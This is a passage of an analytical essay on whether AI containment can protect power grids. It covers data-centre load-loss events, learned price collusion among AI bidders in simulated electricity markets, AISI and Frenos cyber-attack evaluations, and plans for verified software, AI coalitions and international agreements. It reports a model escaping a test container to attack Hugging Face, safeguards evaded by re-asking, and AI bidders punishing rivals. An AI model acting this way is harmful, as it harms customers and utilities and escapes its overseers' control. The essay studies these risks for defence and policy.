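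In a review published in January 2025, NERC recommended that utilities require models of how large customers respond to disturbances, study how much demand a fault could remove, and account for this when setting their reconnection equipment. A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026.

That morning, part of a 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled loose, and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid. Losing that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total of roughly 3,800 MW that PJM, the regional grid operator, reports. As in the Iberian blackout, each disconnection made the next more likely, though here customers disconnected instead of power plants. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits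 in nine minutes.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Unlike the data centres, the AI systems that companies use to sell electricity may adapt to one another. In a typical power market, each generating company offers electricity at some price, and the operator buys the cheapest combination that meets demand. If the companies secretly agree to raise their prices, they break the law. When companies keep prices high without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

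Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms can learn to collude by trial and error, without communicating. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer algorithms based on neural networks learned collusive strategies faster in some runs but not all.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) looked for the same behaviour in a simulated power market with seven buses and four generators. Each AI bidder saw its own sales and profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids. They trained the bidders for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market, which varied in demand (three levels), cost (three patterns) and whether the power lines had limits.

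Prices rose well above the competitive level mainly when the lines had limits. That alone isn't evidence of collusion, because a generator can charge more when a full line keeps its rivals' power out. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked the three most informative cases and applied three tests:

- They forced one bidder to undercut the others, to see whether its rivals would punish it with lower bids and later forgive it.
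- They retrained the bidders with hardly any memory or concern for future profit, to see whether the punishment would disappear.
- They let each bidder in turn grab the best immediate profit, to see whether this would pay at first and then leave the bidders worse off.

Two cases, both with low demand, passed all three tests. The third case failed all of them, so its high prices probably came from the line limits.

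The evidence for learned coordination is good but limited. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose the cases because they looked suspicious, and demand was the same in every round, which makes coordination easier. During training, part of each bidder's learning software also used information about the whole market that real competitors wouldn't share, although the bidders acted separately afterwards.

Pan and colleagues also simulated a market with five generating companies. The companies earned a total of £6,900 a day when they bid their true costs, and £395,000 with bids their AI had learned. Always asking for the highest permitted price would have earned them £598,000. Pan and colleagues did not test for collusion, and all five companies used one shared neural network, so the result is weak evidence about independent rivals. It may fairly represent five companies that buy the same bidding software.

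A gatekeeper that checks line loads would approve all of these bids. The harm is to customers' bills, and it can be detected only by comparing prices across the whole market.

### Who could enforce the contracts

These cases call for different contracts because the systems combine in different ways. The two battery sites interacted by accident, since nobody had checked their designs against each other. A shared fault arises when many sites use the same model or setting, so one error appears at all of them at once. In learned coordination, systems adapt to one another until they reach a result no designer chose.

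| How the systems combine | Contract that would help | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | Each site keeps to its share, and stays connected through an agreed number of dips | The line's owner for one line, a reliability regulator for a region |
| Through a shared fault | No more than a set number of megawatts depends on any one model or setting | The grid operator, with information from AI vendors |
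| Through learned coordination | Bids stay close to costs, and bidders do not punish rivals for low prices | The market regulator |

Accidents are the easiest to prevent. The owner of the 100 MW line can write the 10 MW shares into each site's connection agreement and fit its own limiters. If the owner has to rely on a company's proof instead, it needs evidence that the proof applies to the installed system. Ammann lists providing that evidence as an open problem for ARIA's programme, along with letting a company prove such a claim without revealing its secrets.

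The line's owner can't manage this risk alone across a whole region. PJM notes that data centres were not subject to NERC's reliability standards at the time of the 2026 event. Six days earlier, the energy regulator FERC had ordered NERC to write standards for them by the end of the year, but PJM doesn't expect the rules on staying connected through a dip until 2027. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), NERC's draft would register only sites of 50 MW or more. Thirty sites of 49 MW would not have to register, but together they could drop 1,470 MW, nearly as much as in 2024.

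Contracts with individual sites can each look fine and still fail as a group when the sites share a fault. Suppose 100 sites draw 20 MW each, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dropping off the grid on a given evening, and the operator can cope with losing five. If the sites fail independently, more than five drop off together on about one evening in a billion. If they share a faulty model, all 100 drop off together about every three years, and no test of a single site would distinguish the two cases.

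The operator therefore has to know which sites share a model. Thapa and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a list of the data, models and other parts that each AI system depends on. They warn that shared software can spread failures along paths that don't appear on any map of the physical network. The AI vendor knows who its customers are but usually not which power lines they use. The grid operator has that information but doesn't know what software the customers run, so someone would have to require both to share what they know.

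Learned coordination is the hardest to prevent by contract, because companies that agreed on how to bid would be colluding, so an outside regulator would have to set the terms. The regulator could forbid bidding software to remember past prices, but in the experiment by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou this removed the punishments without reliably lowering the bids. It could limit how far bids may exceed costs, which would act on prices directly, but it would need to know each company's costs. The regulator could also repeat the undercutting test on copies of the companies' software, but it would need all the copies at once, because punishment appears only when the bidders play against each other.

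## Whether containment survives competition between powerful systems

The battery sites, data centres and bidding programs in the last examples were all doing legitimate jobs, and their owners could in principle have agreed on rules. Someone who wants the town to lose power won't agree to them, and neither will an AI that has escaped its owner's control. Honest companies may also refuse limits that their competitors don't follow. So even a perfect container wouldn't prevent attacks from outside it or pressure on the operator to loosen it.

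### An attack from outside

On a cold evening the town draws 80 MW and the contained AI charges the batteries at 20 MW, with a valid proof that the line will stay within 100 MW. Another capable AI, which somebody elsewhere is running without limits, gains control of equipment in the town and switches on 15 MW of unrecorded load. The line now carries 115 MW and produces 32 per cent more heat than at its rating, although the contained AI has kept to every limit.

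The general argument goes like this:

1. Containment restricts only the AI systems whose operators apply it.
2. Some people and organisations with capable AI will not apply it, or will apply it badly.
3. An uncontained AI can attack contained systems and the infrastructure around them.
4. Every guarantee about a contained AI assumes something about its surroundings, such as a maximum for other demand or an honest meter.
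5. An attacker can make those assumptions false.
6. So an operator who contains her own AI perfectly has not secured the grid.

Bad containment is already easy to find. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In one case, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed the case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview. He had expected that an AI might one day hack its way out of a container, but he was surprised that this container had internet access and that nobody looked at it for a week.

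An engineer could answer step 5 by including the attacker in the model. If the gatekeeper always allows for 15 MW of hidden load, it can approve only 5 MW of charging. That delivers 40 MWh over an eight-hour night, half of what the batteries needed in the earlier example. Fresh meter readings help little, because an attacker can switch on the whole load at once, as the data centre can.

The fallback does better if it cuts charging to zero, because the line then carries 95 MW and the overload lasts only as long as the takeover. But an attacker who repeats the attack every night keeps the batteries empty. An attacker with more than 20 MW of hidden load can overload the line even with the batteries switched off.

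Containment still helps during an attack, though a defender could fairly say that keeping attackers out was never its purpose. An attacker who hijacks the battery AI can do no more than the AI could, because the gate checks every request the same way. That protection lasts until the attacker gains access to the gate itself, as the Triton attackers did with the safety controllers at the Saudi refinery.

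### Pressure to loosen the limits

Containment could also wear away without any attack:

1. Containment costs performance. A contained AI charges more slowly, waits for proofs or does fewer jobs.
2. Companies and countries compete with others that may accept looser limits.
3. Whoever loosens a limit gains at once, while much of the added risk falls on other people.
4. So each competitor does better by loosening its limits, whatever the others do.
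5. Over time, the limits become too loose to guarantee much.

Suppose a battery company could earn another £200,000 a year by raising its charging limit, but doing so would create a 1 per cent chance each year of blacking out the town. A blackout would cost £30 million, and the company would have to pay £2 million of that. Its expected cost is £20,000 a year, so it gains £180,000. The expected cost to everyone, including the company, is £300,000 a year, which is £100,000 more than the extra earnings. If the company then cuts its prices, its competitors have to raise their limits too or lose customers.

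Whether the company raises the limit depends on who pays for the damage. If the company were liable for the full £30 million, raising the limit would cost it £100,000 a year on average, so it would leave the limit alone. Mowshowitz favours holding developers strictly liable for what their AI does and letting them work out how to prevent harm, because he thinks governments move too slowly to prescribe techniques. But a company with £2 million in assets can't pay £30 million, so it would also need insurance, and no insurer could cover a catastrophe that bankrupted everyone.

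Dalrymple is more hopeful about step 4. He believes the market rewards developers who make AI trustworthy, because customers avoid AI that behaves badly. Mowshowitz offers two OpenAI models as counterexamples. Customers used o3 heavily although it often lied, because it was the best reasoning model available. GPT-4o flattered people so much that some of them still demand its return. He accepts that customers want reliability, but thinks they want capability more. Both examples are chatbots, and a chatbot's customers bear most of the harm themselves. A battery company's customers would have even less reason to care about a risk to somebody else's town.

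On a power grid, the argument is weaker than it looks, because the owner of the 100 MW line can fit its own limiters so that no battery company can gain an advantage by taking more than its share. Better engineering also reduces the disadvantage of staying safe, as short approvals did for the battery AI.

No single authority sets containment limits for all countries. Dalrymple estimates that the strictest kind of containment suits work worth only 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, so a country that allowed only that kind would give up most of what AI could do for its economy while its rivals did not.

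Attacks can add to this pressure. A utility whose staff can't keep up with an attacker's AI may want its own AI to disconnect customers or change relay settings without waiting for approval. That may be the right decision during the attack. But the utility would be giving its AI more authority while an attacker was trying to take control of that AI, and might never withdraw the extra authority afterwards.

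### Why Dalrymple dropped his main premise

Dalrymple's original plan answered both arguments by assuming that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would take part, leaving no uncontained attacker and no rival with looser limits. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 until 2025 rested on this premise. Researchers would develop a safe method for using AI, and international coordination would then ensure that all these parties used that method or an equivalent one.

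Dalrymple now considers this politically infeasible, for two main reasons. One is Chinese chipmaking. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, which gave other countries some control over how much computing power China could acquire. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported a large Chinese programme to end this dependence. Dalrymple doesn't claim that the programme will succeed, but he argues that China's leaders have reason to believe it will, and so have less reason to accept a joint slowdown.

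His other reason is that alignment has been going better than he expected. He used to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at over 70 per cent, and now puts it below 5 per cent. He says governments would easily agree not to build the most dangerous systems if they all believed the risk was 50 per cent or more. As the risk appears to fall, each side worries less about its own AI and more about a rival secretly breaking the agreement.

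As a rough calculation, let *p* be the chance that an unrestricted race ends in disaster for everyone, and *q* the chance that a rival cheats on an agreement and wins. If a government considers the two outcomes equally bad and ignores everything else, it should sign when *p* is greater than *q*. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent. A government that puts *p* at 50 per cent should then sign, and one that puts it at 5 per cent should keep racing. If a government thinks losing to a rival is only a tenth as bad as a disaster for everyone, it should sign whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. Dalrymple's conclusion therefore depends on how bad governments think defeat would be, as well as how likely they think disaster is.

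Time was also a factor. In 2022 he expected the research to take five to ten years, which many people thought absurdly optimistic. The research may still finish on that schedule, but he says the method would need to be ready now to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence.

On the engineering, he still thinks people could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, after which it might discover new physics that the designers hadn't allowed for. Current technology can't provide the highest security level RAND defines for AI companies, but he expects it within a few years because companies want to protect their models from spies anyway. The AI's jobs would have to be narrow enough for people to audit what counts as a hazard.

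His prediction about containers is hard to test. The failures of summer 2026 don't refute it, because the containers involved were nothing like the ones he has in mind, but they do show that developers who knew how to isolate a model sometimes didn't. An operator who takes containment seriously can still benefit from his engineering, but can no longer expect everyone else to use it.

### ARIA's change of aim

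ARIA's programme changed in a similar way. The 2024 plan depended on successful demonstrations building a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Ammann no longer relies on that consensus forming in time, so the programme has turned to resilience.

ARIA's earlier plan was to run all powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Nearly everyone would have had to adopt them, since one uncontained system may be enough to cause a disaster, so the plan would have worked completely or hardly at all. ARIA's new plan can work in part, because a utility that installs verified software is harder to attack even if nobody else installs any.

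Ammann hasn't entirely dropped the older aim, and still hopes that working examples will change what engineers and regulators believe is possible. The proofs are meant to remove the need to trust the AI that writes them, but she lists among the programme's open questions that how much useful work people can get from that AI still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. ARIA therefore keeps reviewing whether it can assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

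### What AI can already break into

How much this matters depends on what an uncontained AI can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks that its experts build. The first test in the table has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Simulated target | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
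| The same network | A newer version of Mythos | Completed in 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | The newer version of Mythos | Completed in 3 of 10, the first model to do so |
| Company network with stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never completed |
| The same network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Completed in every finished run |

The first result comes from AISI itself, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the two results for the newer version. The last two rows come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They are the most worrying because nobody had deliberately left a weakness for the models to find.

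The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

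A watchful security team might well have stopped some of these attacks. But they are cheap enough that an attacker can afford to fail often. An attacker with $5,000 could make about a hundred attempts at the cost of the quickest run. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds is still 63 per cent.

Company networks also differ from power grids. In October 2026, the security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, including water treatment. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of the models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also counted among the most advanced succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent. The researchers gave the models information about each target and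 did not carry out the plans, so these success rates are for untested plans. Frenos also sells protection against such attacks and didn't name the models. It used fairly simple software to guide them, though, and better software might have raised the scores.

In the same research, the best foreign open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, succeeded 36 per cent of the time, more often than three of the advanced models. The best American open-weight model succeeded 5 per cent of the time.

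Developers of closed models can monitor their customers, block requests and withdraw a model. Developers can do none of this once people have downloaded a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards in the open models barely hindered the testers, who just asked again when one model occasionally refused a task.

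If that gap holds, an open model with the skills that GPT-6 Astra had in September 2026 would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against assuming the gap will hold, because nobody knows whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. Even if the gap doubled, it would be much shorter than the time a utility needs to replace the controllers in hundreds of substations.

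Martin notes that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026. The evidence for this forecast is mostly about what AI can do in tests, but I still think grid operators should plan for the possibility that it is right.

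### Verified software for infrastructure

The most direct response is to make infrastructure too hard to break into. Dalrymple argues that a complete defence is possible against cyberattacks, unlike other attacks, because even a brilliant attacker can't compromise a program with no exploitable flaws. When ARIA changed course in 2025, his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet links that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use.

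At the battery site, such a firewall could sit at each end of the link between the meter and the gatekeeper. Like the software on the HACMS quadcopter, it would discard any message that was malformed or hadn't come from an authorised sender. HACMS took experts years of work, and Ammann hopes AI can now write such proofs far faster. ARIA also plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can train models on them.

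The evidence for hardening is encouraging but incomplete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, tested attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. But three months later GPT-6 Astra got through AISI's hardest network. Later models may breach targets that current ones can't, so a proof would be better evidence than a run of failed attacks.

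The firewall would protect the meter and the batteries, but not against the 15 MW of hidden load, which is in other people's buildings. But the utility doesn't have to secure all of that equipment. With the batteries switched off, the line can survive 20 MW of extra load at peak demand, so if an attacker could switch on 50 MW of equipment remotely, securing 30 MW of it would be enough to protect the line.

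This reply therefore works only if somebody can persuade or compel the owners of that equipment to install verified software, the hardware underneath is sound, and the work is finished before the attacks come. Defenders start at a disadvantage. Martin quotes Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Sabin gives a reason that applies especially to utilities: testing or upgrading industrial equipment can itself interrupt service.

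### A coalition of AIs that exchange proofs

Dalrymple's new plan accepts that there will be rogue AI and relies on trustworthy AI to outnumber it:

1. Developers will produce many AIs with good aims, and some without.
2. Good AIs want much the same things, so they can cooperate. Rogue AIs want different things and mostly can't.
3. To cooperate safely, the good ones must be able to prove things to each other.
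4. With the right tools for proof, they can form a coalition stronger than any rogue AI.
5. The coalition can then defend everyone, for example by writing verified operating systems.

The members would be the companies and people who buy AI, not the laboratories that make it. They would instruct their AI agents to join because they would benefit from membership. The agents would mostly do ordinary business with one another and spend part of their time on public defences.

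Dalrymple thinks the coalition should have between 5 and 31 centres of power. With fewer, one bad member could do too much damage, and with more, the members would struggle to agree on changes to their rules. He based these numbers on a probability calculation he did a few years ago, never wrote up and no longer remembers in detail. He also wants the members to use different underlying models, so that one company's mistake in training can't corrupt a majority of them.

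The independence of the members' models matters more than the number of members. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of having turned bad, and the coalition fails if most of its members are bad. With independent models, a coalition of five fails about 0.9 per cent of the time, and a coalition of 31 fails less than once in 100 million times. But if the 31 members are divided about evenly among only three models, two bad models are enough to make most members bad. The coalition then fails 2.8 per cent of the time, which makes it less reliable than the group of five.

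It is also unclear what the members would prove. An AI can prove that a piece of software never sends a command above 10 MW, but nobody knows how to prove that an AI has good aims. If two battery companies exchange proofs about their limiters, the line is safe whatever either AI's aims are, so they don't need a coalition of AIs with good aims. If the plan does depend on good aims, the proofs don't establish them. Proofs would still reduce how much the members had to take on trust, which is probably their main use here.

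Dalrymple's confidence that there will be enough good AIs comes from years of long conversations with successive models, evidence he admits he can't transfer to anyone else. He also calls the question of how the coalition would start "a bit of a gap in my strategy". His best guess is that many people will try things and one will catch on. An earlier attempt, a site called Moltbook where AI agents could meet, spread quickly and then lost its users because the owners gained nothing from it. He expects the coalition to need at least several more months, and probably a year or two, before it can defend against people who misuse open models.

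Mowshowitz objects on more basic grounds that even if developers had a 95 per cent chance of aligning their AIs, the risk of disaster would be at least 5 per cent. Even AIs that faithfully served their owners would compete for resources on their behalf, and people could lose control in the process.

### Agreements on pace, misuse or a complete halt

If rivalry is the problem, governments could try to limit it. The most ambitious plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitored those above 10²², and restricted research into better training methods. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a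 monitored site.

Scher and colleagues agree with the argument about uncontained attackers, and write that if only cautious countries stop, the others will carry on. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. They think inspectors could verify a global agreement because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few factories can make.

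Dalrymple doubts that anyone could be sure of a rival's abilities, since a country can hide a data centre under a mountain, and AI training doesn't leave traces like those of a nuclear test. Scher and colleagues propose counting chips at the factory, before they can be hidden. This meets his objection as long as inspectors can enter every factory. If China built its own supply chain, the plan would depend on access to Chinese plants, so the chip programme that changed Dalrymple's mind is a problem for their proposal too. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

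A halt to training new models would also be less effective at protecting the grid than at preventing the larger danger it is meant to address. Models that can break into a well-secured company network already exist, and a halt would not remove them. But it would give utilities time to replace equipment while attackers' tools stopped improving.

A slower pace would have a similar but weaker effect. Mowshowitz suggests limiting training runs and the computing power that companies may spend on unreleased models. Delaying public releases alone might not slow development, and would widen the gap between what companies have and what the world can see. As an easy first step, he would exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they could test one another's models and make safety agreements. He argues that most people would happily have used models three months behind the best in return for a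 much lower risk of catastrophe. This approach assumes that governments can see how companies use their own computers.

Dalrymple considers agreements to slow AI development no longer feasible, but thinks an agreement to limit misuse is possible. The United States and China would stop releasing the weights of their most capable models and offer the models only through services that filter dangerous requests. Both could still compete in business and military technology, so neither would have to trust the other much. The agreement would keep the best tools for attacking a utility away from most criminals, if the filters worked and nobody stole the weights. It would not protect the utility from a hostile government, and Dalrymple regards very dangerous military AI as inevitable.

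### One dominant AI or many

Some people expect rivalry between AIs to provide protection. If several AIs have similar power, the strongest may be able to defeat any one of the others but not all of them together, so the others have reason to unite against it. A single rogue system would face many opponents, much as a criminal does in a country where most people obey the law. Developers would also get more than one chance, because a failure in one system need not be final.

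Whether containment survives competition depends on how far ahead the leading system is. Suppose it is three months ahead, AI abilities double every six months, and rivals can add their abilities together. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rivals, so two of them together outmatch it. If AI takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable, and outmatching it takes nine rivals. Mowshowitz's main worry is a cycle of this kind, in which each model trains the next and the interval between models shrinks from a month to a week. Limits on unreleased models would therefore also help preserve a balance of power.

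The view that rival AI systems will keep each other in check also assumes that defence is not much harder than attack. Rivals can punish an attacker afterwards, but that does not stop the attack from cutting off a town's power. A balance that prevents any AI from taking over the world may still allow many blackouts.

Mowshowitz thinks one dominant AI and many competing AIs are both bad outcomes, and that people tend to choose the danger they understand less well. The owners of a dominant AI can limit it strictly, reserving some decisions for people and accepting slower work, because no competitor will overtake them. But a small group then holds enormous power, and nobody outside it is strong enough to check whether the limits are still in place. With many AIs, no group is in charge. Companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI do better than those that don't, until people can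 no longer compete.

Dalrymple prefers many powerful systems. He argues that an endless race has no winner who could seize control, and that the need to repay investors will force AI companies to sell access widely. He still sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance of an unpleasant but not catastrophic concentration of power. He also assigns about 1 per cent to a war between two strong coalitions, and roughly another 1 per cent to a country attacking with a military AI because it wrongly believes it is ahead. He thinks uncertainty about a rival's abilities should discourage such an attack, so he wants politicians to understand that a rival may be further ahead than it appears.
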